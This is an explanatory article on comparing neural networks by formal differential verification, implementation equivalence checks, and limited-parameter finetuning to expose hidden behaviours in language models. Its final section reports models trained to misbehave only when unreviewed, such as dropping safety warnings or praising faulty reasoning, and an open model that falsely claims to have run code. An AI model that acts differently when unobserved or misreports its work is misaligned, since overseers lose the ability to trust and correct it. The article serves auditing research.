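Formal verification aims to prove that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. A successful proof bounds the worst-case distance between the networks over that region.

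*ReluDiff* (2020) explains why calculating the range of each network's output separately is a poor way to bound the difference between them. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 10, and the networks compute 2x and 2.01x. Their outputs run from 0 to 20 and from 0 to 20.1. From the ranges alone, we can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 20.1, because the ranges don't reflect the fact that both networks receive the same x. If both networks computed 2x, this method would still give a bound of 20.

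Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. If a unit has the value h in one network and h′ in the other, and the next weights are w and w′, then

w·h − w′·h′ = w·(h − h′) + (w − w′)·h′.

The result is small when the two networks' weights are close and their earlier values are too. In the example, h and h′ are both x, so the difference is at most 0.01·10 = 0.1. Applying ReLU never increases a difference, but when a unit may be either on or off within the region, the program must approximate, which loosens the bound. If the final bound is above ε, the program splits the region in half and tries again on each part.

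*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that works this way. On pairs of handwritten-digit networks, where one was a pruned copy of the other, VeryDiff proved the required closeness in 352 cases, compared with 175 for the best general-purpose verifier. The general-purpose verifier was better at finding inputs that violate the requirement, with 110 against VeryDiff's 62.

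The problem is also hard in principle. Earlier work showed that deciding whether two ReLU networks' outputs stay within ε of each other throughout a region is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues prove the same for deciding whether the two networks always give the same label. A disagreement is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists may take far longer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the networks' size. Particular pairs can still be easy, especially when their weights are close.

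### Proving that labels match

A bound on the difference in scores does not guarantee matching labels, because a small difference can change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues found that following the difference through the layers did not help them prove that labels match, and it slowed the proof down.

They therefore require agreement only where the reference network is confident. When that network gives a label a probability of at least 0.9, its score for that label exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the two networks' scores for each label differ by at most 1.09, the other network must choose the same label.

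They tested this on networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make small networks attractive. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 cases, compared with 18 for the general-purpose verifier. The proofs cover much larger regions than the usual neighbourhoods around single data points, but they exclude inputs on which the reference network is unsure. For some networks, the proof worked only where the reference network was at least 99.99999 per cent confident, which leaves most of the region without a guarantee.

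### The size of networks and regions

Verification methods are often tested on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses larger networks, CIFAR-10 classifiers with five layers of 2,048 units. It compares each classifier with a pruned copy while 30 of a photograph's 1,024 pixels vary and the rest stay fixed.

They also relax the requirement, so that the outputs have to be close on only 99.99 per cent of the region. Their program calculates two simple functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks from above and below, then uses the variance of those functions to calculate an upper limit on how often the difference can exceed ε. With 5 per cent of the network pruned and ε = 0.075, the strict guarantee held when the chosen pixels varied by up to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the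 relaxed guarantee held up to 0.37.

That is a modest gain for giving up certainty. It also brings back an input distribution, because measuring "99.99 per cent of the region" means weighting all parts of the region equally. A rare trigger could fall within the remaining 0.01 per cent.

The choice of region matters even for a strict proof. If the region includes every possible value of the pixels in one corner of a photograph, the proof covers every mark that fits in that corner, including marks nobody has thought of. It doesn't cover marks elsewhere in that photograph or marks on other photographs. For text, it's less clear what a useful region would be.

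Differential verification also works best when one network is a lightly modified copy of the other, because their units then correspond. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a copy that uses polynomial activation functions so that it can run on encrypted data. Networks trained from different seeds have no such correspondence, and the bound on their difference can quickly become too large to be useful.

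Larger models can be compared when both sides have the same weights. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents a tool that compares two programs running the same language model by matching their calculations step by step. The tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems that developers confirmed. Some steps are too opaque for a proof, so the tool checks them on random inputs, which means part of the evidence still comes from sampling.

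### Comparing responses to a little training

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test whether a small amount of training brings out a behaviour that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Their idea is that a model that already has the behaviour in some situations needs less training to show it everywhere. The method has four steps:

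1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model on them briefly, changing only a random share of the adjustable weights, typically between 3 and 25 per cent.
3. Measure how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts, and divide by the result of training all the adjustable weights.
4. Repeat with models that should not have the behaviour, or with other behaviours in the same model.

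Limiting the number of weights that can change is essential, because every model learns the behaviour when all of its weights can change. However, if the limit is too low, no model can learn it.

Kane and colleagues trained five models with 8 billion parameters to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. For example, one left out warnings about obvious dangers, and another praised faulty reasoning. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten prompting methods for eliciting the behaviour could not distinguish the models from their controls. When only 5 per cent of the weights were then trained, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs.

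Without control models, the method identified the behaviour in four of the five models. It failed on the model that left long tasks unfinished, a behaviour that none of the models learned easily.

The method also distinguished seven models in another research group's test suite from the model they were built on. In this test, the training examples were related, but not identical, to the hidden behaviours. But Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviours relatively clearly, which made the task easier.

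Another experiment tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. An earlier search through many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The search had found no prompts that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the weights, the model reached 64 per cent of the full-training score for false claims about code, and 0 per cent for the other two behaviours.

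Kim's rescaled transformers showed that models can compute the same function but respond to training at different speeds, so a faster response does not prove that the functions differ. This is a particular concern when comparing models with different designs, as Kane and colleagues did when they compared Gemma, which tends to express distress in long conversations, with Qwen and OLMo. Testing several behaviours in one model avoids the problem, although some behaviours may be easier to learn than others.

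An auditor can use the method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. The auditor needs examples of the behaviour, so they can find only behaviours they already suspect. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there, and have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.
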